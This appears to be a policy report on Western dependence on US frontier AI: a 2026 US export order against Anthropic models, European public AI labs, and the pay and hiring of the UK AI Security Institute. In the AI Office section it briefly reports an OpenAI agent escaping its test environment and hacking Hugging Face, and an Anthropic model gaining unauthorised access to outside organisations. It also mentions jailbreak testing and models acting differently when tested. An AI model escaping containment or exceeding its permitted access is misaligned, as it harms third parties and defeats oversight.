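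Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but refuses more harmless coding requests than before.

Anthropic went further in its own list of commitments. It promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work with government testers, and a large allocation of computing power for testing and research. It made no comparable promises to allied governments. After the dispute, the US government had better access to Anthropic's models than before, while allied governments had at best regained their earlier access.

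### What allied governments did

Keir Starmer's government spent the first weekend lobbying the White House for a British exemption. *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* (The Next Web) reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. The EU also lobbied for an exemption, according to *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026). The European Commission said that security was a shared problem and that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

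Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was milder. He told reporters that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be at fault if they did not learn from what happened and diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

Amodei and other company heads attended the G7 summit in France that week. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the European leaders' meeting with Trump and the companies did not cover the order and produced nothing conclusive. There is no sign that allied lobbying shortened the shutdown.

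Officials at national AI safety institutes made a more modest request at a July meeting in Seoul, where delegates called for earlier access to relevant US government information before any similar action (Yoo, 2026, *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*). In Singapore, a member of parliament asked how far behind the frontier the country could acceptably be. The digital ministry's answer (MDDI, 2026) began by describing frontier models as helpful for specific uses, such as advanced research.

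### AISI's access during the shutdown

AISI had tested both models before their release. In a short trial, it made progress towards a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. According to Anthropic, nobody else outside the company had got that far.

It is not publicly known whether AISI kept its access after 12 June. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had been one of a handful of organisations with early access, and that the models were now unavailable worldwide. The exchange does not make clear whether AISI still had a copy. The order had no known exception for friendly governments, so the institute probably lost both models, though it could have carried on with Anthropic's older ones. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber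 testing* shows that AISI was running Mythos 5 in its own tests by 28 July, so any gap in access lasted less than seven weeks.

### When companies withhold models

A company can also decide on its own to withdraw foreign governments' access or never grant it. In April 2026 Anthropic judged an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release and gave it only to selected defenders of critical software. Anthropic let AISI test it. Germany's federal cybersecurity agency talked with Anthropic but had no direct access for testing, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was about to join Project Glasswing. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September.

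Britain got access to the model months before the EU despite being a smaller market, most likely because AISI had testers whose work was useful to Anthropic. This is some of the best evidence for building a public testing body.

But that access depends on goodwill. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* calls this the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no reason. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of the Financial Times story, says some British officials suspected that the Trump administration had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, but nobody had confirmed this. In ITPro's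 *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, the Cabinet Office points out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the week before.

That reassurance did not last long. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September OpenAI was also holding back a new model, and that the White House had asked companies to have new models tested in the US before AISI saw them. If the report is right, an informal request can do much of what the June order did, without a letter that anyone could challenge in court.

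Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, which had proposed Sentinel three years earlier, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years "is unserious". He argued that the US government now sees its lead in AI as a security asset, and may see a British-led network of testers as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, called the decision a worrying precedent and noted that AISI has more capacity than CAISI. He thinks the US also loses when AISI cannot test a model.

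A company could also keep its strongest model for its own staff. A government agreement guaranteeing allies the same access as American customers would then be worth little, because American customers would have no access either. An outside government would want permission for its testers to examine the models the company uses internally.

### Whether to build or bargain

Many people in Britain took the June order as proof that dependence is unsafe. Researchers at Oxford told Parliament that the country could not rely on access to the most advanced AI, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that restrictions would happen again. He said the institute could lead a team to train a British model for millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars. BAE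 Systems, Babcock and other companies announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. The order also prompted a proposal for a laboratory shared by several countries.

A model of the kind Tarassenko described probably would not have helped in June. British users still had Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, and a model trained for a few million pounds would almost certainly have been weaker than all three. Such a model would be useful if the US cut off every American model at once. Even then, Britain could download an open-weight model instead of paying to train one, although the best are Chinese and Tarassenko warned against relying on those. Replacing Fable 5 would take a frontier laboratory costing billions of pounds a year, and the US could restrict the chips it needed.

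The opposing view is that allies should bargain. The public lost Fable 5 for less than three weeks, in what looks largely like a domestic dispute. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, said the episode could be a one-off. A paper from the University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guarantees of access with each other rather than rely on commercial contracts, and invest only in the AI capability that a mid-sized country can afford. British ministers say they want leverage, meaning technologies that other countries cannot do without, and have committed £1.1 billion to AI hardware partly for this reason.

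Allies have something to bargain with, because the Trump administration runs a programme to sell American AI abroad, and foreign customers will hesitate to buy a system that Washington might switch off. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, said the order showed that the strategy behind the programme no longer mattered to decision-makers. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the American approach volatile. That volatility also makes bargaining harder, because a guarantee from one part of this administration might not bind another.

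Britain's existing advantages also helped it less than some expected. The New Statesman (2026) described a forecast in which the US grants access in tiers and puts Britain in the top one because it belongs to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. In June Britain was a member and had AISI, but it still got no exemption.

On the June evidence alone, bargaining is a better response than building a frontier laboratory. A laboratory would be very expensive, and the order removed only two models for 18 days while close substitutes were available. The September reports make it harder to treat the order as a one-off, but they concern access for testers, and a national model would not let AISI examine Anthropic's next one. Britain could start by asking for early information, as the delegates in Seoul wanted, and for a written exemption for public testing bodies.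 Both requests would take few resources, and Britain would learn something even from a refusal.

### A longer or targeted denial

The June order was a mild test of dependence. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few hospitals or banks can have come to rely on it, despite press reports of disrupted workflows. Withdrawing a model that organisations had used for a year would do much more damage. The order also applied to only one company. If it had covered OpenAI and Google as well, foreign users would have had to fall back on open-weight models, and the longer they were cut off, the more they would have missed.

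Americans lost the models too, which probably helped end the shutdown. Parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), and American companies and security researchers complained loudly. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have cut off only foreigners, and most of that domestic pressure would not have arisen.

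Something like this happened on a small scale with Mythos 5. American organisations began to get it back on 26 June. Techzine reported that after the controls ended, it was still available only to approved US organisations. ENISA, which had expected to join Glasswing in June, waited until September and then did not get version 5.1. Evidently, a foreign public body can wait months for a model that American organisations are already using, even when no export order is in force.

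The US also did not single out one ally, for example to win a trade dispute. If it had singled out Britain, Britain might have retaliated, found support from other governments, or given way. In June, Britain asked for a favour and, as far as is publicly known, made no threats.

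## The European Union's researchers and its public AI laboratories

If Britain cannot count on the US, it might turn to the EU. In 2023, Blair and Hague ruled this out because they thought, on little evidence, that the EU lacked the necessary technical community. Better data on researchers now exist, and European governments have since backed three projects that aim to produce frontier models or set up new laboratories.

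### How many AI researchers the EU has

One way to count top researchers is by who presents papers at NeurIPS, the largest and most prestigious AI conference. The Economist took a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting and traced where their authors had studied and now worked. About 37% worked for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. In its country figures, the EU states together accounted for a little under 10% and Britain for 4%.

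The EU has more than twice as many of these researchers as Britain. But Britain has nearly three times as many per head, because its population is less than a sixth of the EU's. Germany has 210, close to Britain's 230, and France has 103. The US has more than three times as many as the whole EU.

These numbers probably overstate the EU's standing. The Economist points out that leading American researchers increasingly work in secretive frontier labs, whose staff have less reason to present at conferences. The same is likely to be true of many Google DeepMind employees in London. The Star's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026) reports an even lower figure from a separate count by the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy, who found that all of Europe, including Britain and Switzerland, produced less than 10% of the papers accepted by a global AI conference.

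The EU does better in broader workforce data. *Talent in, Talent out* (Pal, Schneider and Lazzaroni, 2026) uses online career profiles to map more than 1.6 million technical AI workers up to September 2025. It separately counts people whose jobs involve developing, applying or researching deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Germany had more than 17,000 of them, which put it fourth in a ranking that leaves out China for lack of data, and it was catching up with Britain. Amsterdam had more of them per inhabitant than any city except San Francisco and Seattle.

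The yearly changes in this dataset are hard to believe. Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* reports that the number of AI researchers and engineers rose by 65% in Germany and 117% in Italy in one year and fell by 45% in France, but warns that the method may account for some of this. Countries rarely gain or lose half their specialists in a year, so much of the change probably reflects how people described their jobs online or how the software classified them. The totals deserve some caution for the same reason.

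The data on training are steadier. In Germany, 49.8% of AI workers had earned their first degree in the country, up from 46% a year earlier. In Finland, the share rose from 50.2% to 59.1%. Pal and colleagues take this as a sign that investment in education is working and that countries are keeping more of the people they train.

The EU may be gaining about as many AI workers as it loses while its most experienced people keep leaving. For the first time in years, more AI workers move from the US to Europe than in the other direction, though Science|Business describes the margin as very small, and it comes mainly from a steep fall in moves to the US. *The AI brain drain* (Kiorri, 2026) reports that many of Europe's best researchers, engineers and founders still leave, mostly for the US, Britain or the Gulf. Their departure would badly hurt a new laboratory, which needs a few dozen senior people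 much more than it needs thousands of engineers.

The EU has put some money into reversing the flow of researchers. Bruegel's *How much research talent could Europe grab from the US?* describes a €500 million package to attract researchers in all fields, with larger grants for those who relocate. A separate €58 million is for training and keeping AI specialists, according to ITPro's *Will the future of AI be made in Europe?* These sums are reasonable for university posts but would do little to match the pay at frontier labs.

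### University research and frontier experience

Most of these counts do not separate researchers who publish good papers from those who have trained a frontier model. Training one is mostly engineering. A team has to prepare enormous amounts of data, keep thousands of chips working together for weeks and find out why a run is going wrong before it wastes millions. People learn this by doing it, and few organisations give them the chance.

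Prosus' *The talent paradox*, a report from a technology investor, comes closest to separating the two. It finds about 325,000 AI specialists each in Europe and the US, and a similar number of researchers, with roughly 50,000 in Europe and 56,000 in the US. But they work in different places:

| | Europe | US |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers at universities and institutes | 28,447 | 21,923 |
| AI researchers at companies | 27,705 | 39,108 |

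Some people appear in both rows. "Europe" in counts like this usually includes Britain, so the EU's own figures would be lower, and its share of company researchers would probably fall further without London. Most company researchers have never trained a frontier model, so the table understates the American lead in frontier training experience.

European companies can evidently build competent large models, but none is near the frontier. In September 2026 the Spanish company Multiverse Computing released Quasar 438B, which scored 43 on a widely used index of AI capability from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Multiverse Computing's *Introducing Quasar 438B* calls this the highest score of any European model. Mistral Medium 3.5, from the best-known French developer, scored 30. A large model from the American chipmaker Nvidia scored 38, and the leader at the time, Anthropic's Claude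 Opus 5, scored 63.

Europe's private developers have also struggled to stay independent. The Canadian company Cohere bought Germany's Aleph Alpha in April 2026, which leaves Mistral as the EU's main private hope.

### The AI Office and restricted models

The EU's shortage of frontier experience should matter less for testing companies' models than for building its own, and the AI Office could do this testing. The office is part of the European Commission and enforces the rules on general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy officials as well as technologists. The office pays on the EU's civil service scales, which are far below what frontier labs offer.

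The EU has had poor access to the most sensitive models. After Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commission did not answer questions about whether the AI Office had received it, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. By May, Britain's AISI was still the only European public body that had tested the model. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times, and that the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, avoided saying whether it had asked for access. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* says the Commission had been trying to get access for weeks.

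OpenAI, by contrast, offered the Commission a comparable model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, without being asked. EU officials' access to a dangerous model therefore depended on which company had built it.

Regnier said this would change in August 2026, when the AI Office gained powers to enforce the AI Act. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, he said the Commission would then make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it. On 1 June he welcomed the prospect of access for the cybersecurity agency ENISA. The US then issued its export order. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that the offer had not yet led to access. ENISA got the model only in September, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*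 (2026).

The new powers may have helped, since access came within weeks of their taking effect, but the end of the US controls may have mattered just as much. The model went to ENISA, the cybersecurity agency, whose remit is narrower than the AI Office's. ENISA can judge how well a model hacks, but the AI Act also covers other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

In October the AI Office used its powers to request information from OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews story, says the companies had voluntarily published documents that the office found insufficient. Legal experts dispute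 whether the AI Act covers incidents like these.

The EU's AI Office can demand answers from any company that wants to sell in a market of 450 million people. Britain's AISI has skilled testers but no such power, so it depends on companies' goodwill. Demanding documents is a poor substitute for testing, though, because officials must know enough to ask the right questions and notice when an answer is incomplete. The AI Office would be much stronger than either body is now if it had AISI's testers.

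### Three projects to build European AI

Three public schemes aim higher than testing. They differ a good deal in what the state would own at the end.

| Project | Who runs it | What governments provide | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA | A consortium led by Domyn, an Italian company | Time on the EU's shared supercomputers | Model due in 2027 |
| Next Frontier AI | Ten competing teams | €125 million from Germany | Running since July |
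| European Future AI Initiative | A non-profit laboratory owned by a group of states | Computing time, still under study | Operations due to start in spring 2027 |

Only the European Future AI Initiative would create a public laboratory of the kind Blair and Hague meant. The other two pay private developers, although they could still train people a public laboratory might later hire.

### EUROPA and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge

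The European Commission launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge in February 2026. According to the Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026), the challenge would select one project to train an open model that outperforms the state of the art on a range of tasks. The model needed the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The prize was one year's use of up to 2.5% of the capacity of EuroHPC, the EU's network of shared supercomputers.

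On 19 June, a week after the US order against Anthropic, the European Commission named the EUROPA consortium as the winner. Its announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), says the consortium's model will cover all 24 official EU languages and perform at the forefront of global AI. Domyn's partners in the consortium include two institutes of Fraunhofer, Germany's publicly funded network for applied research. The model's planned size has since grown to about 500 billion parameters, with release expected in 2027 (葉, 2026, *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*).

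Domyn has built large models before. heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model* lists one with 263 billion parameters and an earlier one with 355 billion, both for regulated industries such as finance. EUROPA is therefore only moderately larger. Size is a weak guide to quality. Quasar has 438 billion parameters, enough to meet the Commission's target, but in September it was still 20 points behind the best model.

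EuroHPC has bought 12 supercomputers, and the rules for the EU's planned "gigafactories", described below, imply that its largest site has roughly 25,000 AI chips. If all 12 machines were that big, EUROPA's prize of 2.5% of their capacity would come to 7,500 chips. Most are much smaller, so its share is probably less than the 5,760 recent Nvidia chips that Domyn already has, according to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*. Mistral has financed a data centre near Paris with 13,800 chips.

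This is still a big improvement for a public project. The Commission's previous AI challenge, in 2024, gave four start-ups 8 million computing hours to share, according to LUMI, the Finnish site of one of the supercomputers. If those were GPU-hours, they equal about 900 chips running for a year.

aicentral, in *Sovereign Compute*, makes two criticisms that seem right. The Commission put everything on a single winner, so it has no fallback if Domyn fails. And the requirement to cover 24 languages pulls against the aim of reaching the frontier. There is little digital text in some of the smaller languages, which a larger model cannot fix, and few good tests of whether a model behaves safely in them. The language requirement makes sense if the purpose is to serve public offices from Malta to Lithuania. It makes less sense as a way to catch up with Anthropic.

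From the state's point of view, EUROPA resembles Genesis-Science-1 in the US, except that in the American project the company finds the chips, while in EUROPA governments supply at least some of them. In both projects, a private company leads the training and will probably gain most of the experience. Fraunhofer's involvement could leave some of that experience in public research, depending on how much of the engineering its staff do.

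### SPRIND's competition

SPRIND, Germany's federal agency for breakthrough innovation, began its Next Frontier AI competition in July 2026 with ten teams, €125 million and a two-year timetable. SPRIND takes no shares in return for the money. Jano Costard, who runs SPRIND's competitions, said that global competition was moving too fast to wait for others to enter the market (TechCentral.ie, *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*, 2026).

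SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* sets out funding of up to €25 million per team, paid in stages. SPRIND drops some teams after each stage and will help up to three finalists each raise up to €1 billion to found a frontier lab. If three finalists received the full €25 million each, the other seven teams would share €50 million, or about €7 million each.

Backing ten teams provides the fallback that EUROPA lacks. The funding is enough to test a new idea on a modest scale, but far too little to train a frontier model. The plan therefore depends on investors putting up to €3 billion into three laboratories that would be two years old. If they did, Europe would gain frontier labs, but these would be private companies, and an American buyer could acquire one just as Cohere acquired Aleph Alpha. SPRIND's method could help show whether Europe has enough people to start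 a frontier lab, but it would do little to give governments their own capacity.

### The European Future AI Initiative

France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative in Paris on 2 December 2026, with the Commission's support. According to Libnanews, the states will pool computing time in a new European digital infrastructure consortium, a legal body through which EU countries can run shared projects, and the consortium will own a laboratory set up as a non-profit company. The laboratory will hire the researchers, choose the projects and divide the computing time among them.

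This structure could help with recruitment. A company can set its own salaries, unlike a department of the Commission, and is somewhat removed from any one minister. Seven governments could still interfere through the consortium, but they would have to agree first. Neither body exists yet, and the laboratory has no director. An advisory committee that includes Bernhard Schölkopf, a well-known German machine learning researcher, will help choose one.

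The French presidency puts the resources for the first phase at more than €1 billion. Most of that comes from the American chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns Lidl. The two companies have promised more than €800 million over five years, according to the Polish newspaper Super Express. Part of it will be computing time and help from engineers, and the founders have not said how much will be cash.

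Even if all the funding were cash, it would come to about €160 million a year. That is roughly a seventh of DeepMind's budget before its 2023 merger and a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on research and development in 2025. It would pay for about 60 people at the amount OpenAI's British arm spends per employee.

The computing plan is more impressive. The seven states are studying whether to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, since a year has 8,760 hours. It is nearly four times what the British review proposed in 2023 for all the country's researchers, and a little over a third of the 30,000 chips that Blair and Hague asked for. It is also somewhat fewer chips than in Mistral's one data centre near Paris.

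The usefulness of those hours will depend on where the chips are. A laboratory with 11,400 chips in one building could train a fairly large model. With the same number of hours spread across a dozen national supercomputers, in slots between weather forecasts and physics simulations, it could run many small experiments but no large ones. The launch document does not list the sites or each state's share of the hours.

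The founders want the laboratory to work on models of the physical world, which predict how a scene will change after an action, and on new learning methods, simulation and tools for scientific research. They do not plan to compete with chatbots. Their plan suits a small budget much better than competing with OpenAI would. It also resembles Sentinel's objective of broadening the range of AI designs.

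In other respects the laboratory is quite unlike Sentinel. The aims that Libnanews and Super Express list do not include testing companies' models or finding ways to control them. The laboratory could achieve all of those aims and advance AI without any government learning more about Mythos or its successors. Its scientists could at least advise governments, and the founders could add safety research later, since the director will set the first programmes.

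### Ambition and delay

The Initiative appears to have grown out of a more ambitious plan. *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a "European Frontier AI Initiative" that France, Germany and the Commission meant to launch in the first quarter of 2026. It was to be the best-funded non-profit of its kind in the world and to develop models that "push the frontiers of AI". In March, MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* still reported plans for a world-leading laboratory. When the Initiative launched in December, the word "Frontier" in its name had been changed to "Future", and the start of operations had moved to the second quarter of 2027.

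CFG supported the earlier plan, but its figures suggest why the founders may have scaled back their ambitions. It cites estimates that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models, and that the cost is rising 3.5-fold each year. Its blueprint for a "CERN for AI" had a €35 billion budget. By that standard, the Initiative has only enough funding for an excellent research institute.

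The delay is a problem for the same reason. A plan that was small by frontier standards in early 2026 will be even smaller relative to the leading companies when the laboratory opens more than a year later. The delay does less harm to research on new designs, where a good idea can matter more than the size of the computer.

CFG defends the project by arguing that a non-profit can take on risky, long-term research that companies neglect because they are under pressure to release products. CFG wanted the laboratory to concentrate on making models more reliable and easier to interpret, and to admit partners from outside the EU, including Britain. In its advice on leadership, it cites the founding of AISI as a partial model. The December plan keeps the long-term research but so far contains less about reliability.

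### Gigafactories and the headline sums

The laboratory will need more computing power if it does well, and this might come from the gigafactories, very large AI data centres that the EU wants companies to build with public support. In July 2026 the EU invited bids for up to seven, with a total investment of more than €30 billion. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* says they will be open to universities and public authorities as well as businesses.

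Critics say that sums like this one are mostly not new public money. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories* that €20 billion of the €30 billion total would come from private investors, €5 billion from the EU and €5 billion from national governments. Only €1 billion of the EU's share, about a thirtieth of the total, is available now. The rest depends on a budget for 2028 to 2034 that the member states have not yet agreed.

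Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* reports companies' complaints that the subsidy pays only for chips, not for buildings, electricity or staff. Some companies that had shown interest were having second thoughts, as they doubted that enough customers would rent computing power to train their own models.

The complaint about repackaging goes back to February 2025, when Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to invest €200 billion in AI. The law firm Bird & Bird noted in *Paris AI Summit* that the EU's first contribution would come from existing programmes, such as its main research fund. EUROPA's prize is similar, because it is time on supercomputers that the EU had already bought.

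The Commission's defenders have a partial answer. A senior official quoted in Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro* said that existing computers were already saturated with demand, which contradicts the claim that nobody wants the capacity. Domyn argues in *Europe Is Defining Its Place in the AI Race* (2026) that people who describe Europe as merely catching up overlook how much is already under way, although it has an interest in saying so.

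There is also a good case for reusing existing computers. A GPU-hour on an old machine trains a model just as well as one on a new machine, and a laboratory that shares public computers can start years before a new data centre opens. If the machines are saturated, though, every hour that goes to EUROPA or the new laboratory comes from some other scientist. The EU can fairly call this a change of priorities, but it is misleading to count those hours as new investment.

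The timetable matters more to the laboratory than the accounting. The Commission expects to choose the winning bids in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts, so in the second half of 2028 at the earliest. Even a small gigafactory would have at least 25,000 chips, enough for more than twice the Initiative's planned computing time. Until then, the laboratory will have to rely on existing machines and whatever AMD and Schwarz Digits provide.

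The gigafactories will not end the EU's dependence on the US either. The same official admitted that American suppliers such as Nvidia were "omnipresent", and the Commission has signed letters of intent with three American chipmakers. The US could restrict chips as it restricted Fable 5, though taking back chips already running in Europe would be harder than switching off a model.

### What remains of the 2023 premise

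The EU has more than twice as many good AI researchers as Britain by the NeurIPS count, and more than enough to staff a testing body of a few hundred people, so Blair and Hague were wrong if they meant that it has too few. If the AI Office cannot test frontier models as well as AISI can, the more likely causes are how the EU hires, what it pays and how long companies make it wait for access.

The EU still lacks people who have trained frontier models. Europe produces plenty of researchers, but many of the most ambitious go to companies elsewhere that have the money and computers to train large models. Britain has much the same weakness, because its most experienced people work for Google.

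EUROPA could give the EU a team with frontier experience in 2027 if its model is only a few months behind the best American ones. The premise would then be hard to defend. A model that scored about as well as Quasar would only confirm that Europeans can build large models, which is already clear.

The European Future AI Initiative could also overturn the premise by drawing experienced people out of the companies. The choice of director will be an early sign of whether it will. Someone who had led a large project at DeepMind, OpenAI or Mistral would bring colleagues along, and would be unlikely to accept the job without guarantees on pay and computing power. Appointing an administrator or a part-time professor would suggest that the governments had settled for a network of university projects.

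Britain can benefit from some of this work without waiting for the answer. It could download EUROPA's model like anyone else. It might also be able to join the Initiative. The founders say their consortium will be open to other states, but they have not said whether that includes countries outside the EU. Neither step would give Britain advance knowledge of what the American labs are about to release, and the EU currently has less of that knowledge to share than Britain does.

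## How Britain's AI Security Institute recruits and pays

Britain gets its advance knowledge of American models through the AI Security Institute (AISI), the closest any government has come to building Sentinel. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. Apart from senior leaders, none earns more than £145,000 a year, far less than the frontier labs pay. AISI is therefore a good test of whether a government can hire people who understand frontier models without matching the labs' pay.

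### Origins and structure

When Blair and Hague published their proposal in June 2023, the British government already had a Foundation Model Taskforce. It had been at work since April, according to the OECD's *AI Security Institute* (2026), and soon became the Frontier AI Taskforce. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in Downing Street that year. In an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile of the institute, he later recalled that the pace of development "was surprising even to them".

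In November 2023 Sunak launched the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, at a summit at Bletchley Park. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's work on risks such as biological weapons and cyber-attacks.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) compares itself to a start-up inside government on its *About* page, but it is legally part of a government department. Unlike the research funder ARIA, it has to negotiate exceptions to civil service rules. The prime minister can also move it at will. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just taken office, broke up the science department and transferred AISI to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). Being closer to the prime minister probably helps AISI more than it hurts,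 but a different prime minister could reverse the move just as quickly.

Blair and Hague wanted a technical expert in charge, such as the head of a frontier lab. AISI's first director was Oliver Ilott, who went on to a senior post in the science department. In 2025 Adam Beaumont, the former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, replaced him as interim director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. Researchers held the posts just below director. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer until September 2026, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, a research director, had worked at DeepMind and the University of Oxford. So although no former lab head has run the institute, the people choosing its research had worked at the labs.

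### Exceptions to the hiring rules

The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, makes sure that British departments fill jobs through fair and open competition. It tested exceptions with AISI that let the institute hire specialists quickly. In return, the commission publishes every exception it approves for senior posts. It has since extended the approach to other organisations (Civil Service Commission, *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority*, 2026). Leung said the process had allowed AISI to compete with employers around the world for sought-after people.

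The ordinary rules, even well-meant ones, can make it harder to hire researchers. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Peter Wallich, a former adviser on AI risk at the institute, gives the example of name-blind recruitment. Hiding a candidate's name reduces bias, but in a small field the best evidence about a researcher is usually their published work, which has their name on it. Wallich also criticises standardised interview panels and rigid promotion structures. In a talk published by AI Engineer, a member of another technical team backed by Downing Street similarly complained that the standard process was not designed to find exceptional technical people.

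AISI gives candidates for research posts a technical assessment and a research interview, as a company would. It asks for a record of good work, which can include blog posts as well as academic papers.

The institute can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. Candidates for other jobs must meet the usual civil service nationality requirements, for example by being Commonwealth citizens. This matters because many experienced people are not British. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

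Security vetting limits what foreign recruits can do. The two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years' recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. Some jobs don't need clearance, so a researcher who has just arrived from California can start testing models at once, but may be unable to discuss the results with intelligence officers who know which groups are trying to build a weapon. Wallich says slow and restrictive vetting keeps some experts from sharing what they know in classified settings. The problem will grow if more of the work becomes secret, as it has in the US since the June order on classified benchmarks.

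### The technical talent allowance

Civil service pay bands are too low to attract many AI researchers, so the AI Security Institute (AISI) adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary, which employees receive as ordinary pay. AISI's June 2026 job advert, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, gives the full scale. The last column below applies the employer's pension contribution of 28.97% of base salary.

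| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total salary | Pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £37,150 | £27,850–£37,850 | £65,000–£75,000 | about £10,800 |
| 4 | £44,195 | £40,805–£50,805 | £85,000–£95,000 | about £12,800 |
| 5 | £58,040 | £46,960–£56,960 | £105,000–£115,000 | about £16,800 |
| 6 | £71,525 | £53,475–£63,475 | £125,000–£135,000 | about £20,700 |
| 7 | £71,525 | £73,475 | £145,000 | about £20,700 |

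At the top level, the allowance is more than half the salary. Non-technical staff do not get one. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead* advert offered £54,415, about half of what a researcher on a similar base salary earns.

The June advert was for someone to study whether models behave differently when they detect they are being tested. AISI expected to fill the post at level 4, or level 5 for an exceptional candidate. A researcher with hands-on experience of large language models would therefore typically start on £85,000 to £95,000, well below the ceiling.

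Pay has risen little since the institute opened. The first adverts, in November 2023, offered £85,000 to £135,000, according to The Stack, a technology news site, which put the average civil servant's salary in London at about £39,000. The top salary is now £145,000, about 7% more. The way AISI calculates the allowance helps to limit increases. Tech Nation's *Principal Platform/ Product Security Engineer*, which appears to be an older advert, offers the same top salary, but £2,755 less of it is base pay and £2,755 more is allowance. When the civil service raised base pay, AISI cut the allowance by the same amount, so an employee at the top gained only about £800 a year in pension contributions.

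### What the labs pay

The best figure for private pay in London is the £2.3 million that OpenAI's British arm spent per employee in 2025. That is about 16 times AISI's maximum salary and 25 times its salary for a typical research post. The arm has about as many staff as AISI has researchers and engineers, but its staff cost nearly four times AISI's entire annual budget.

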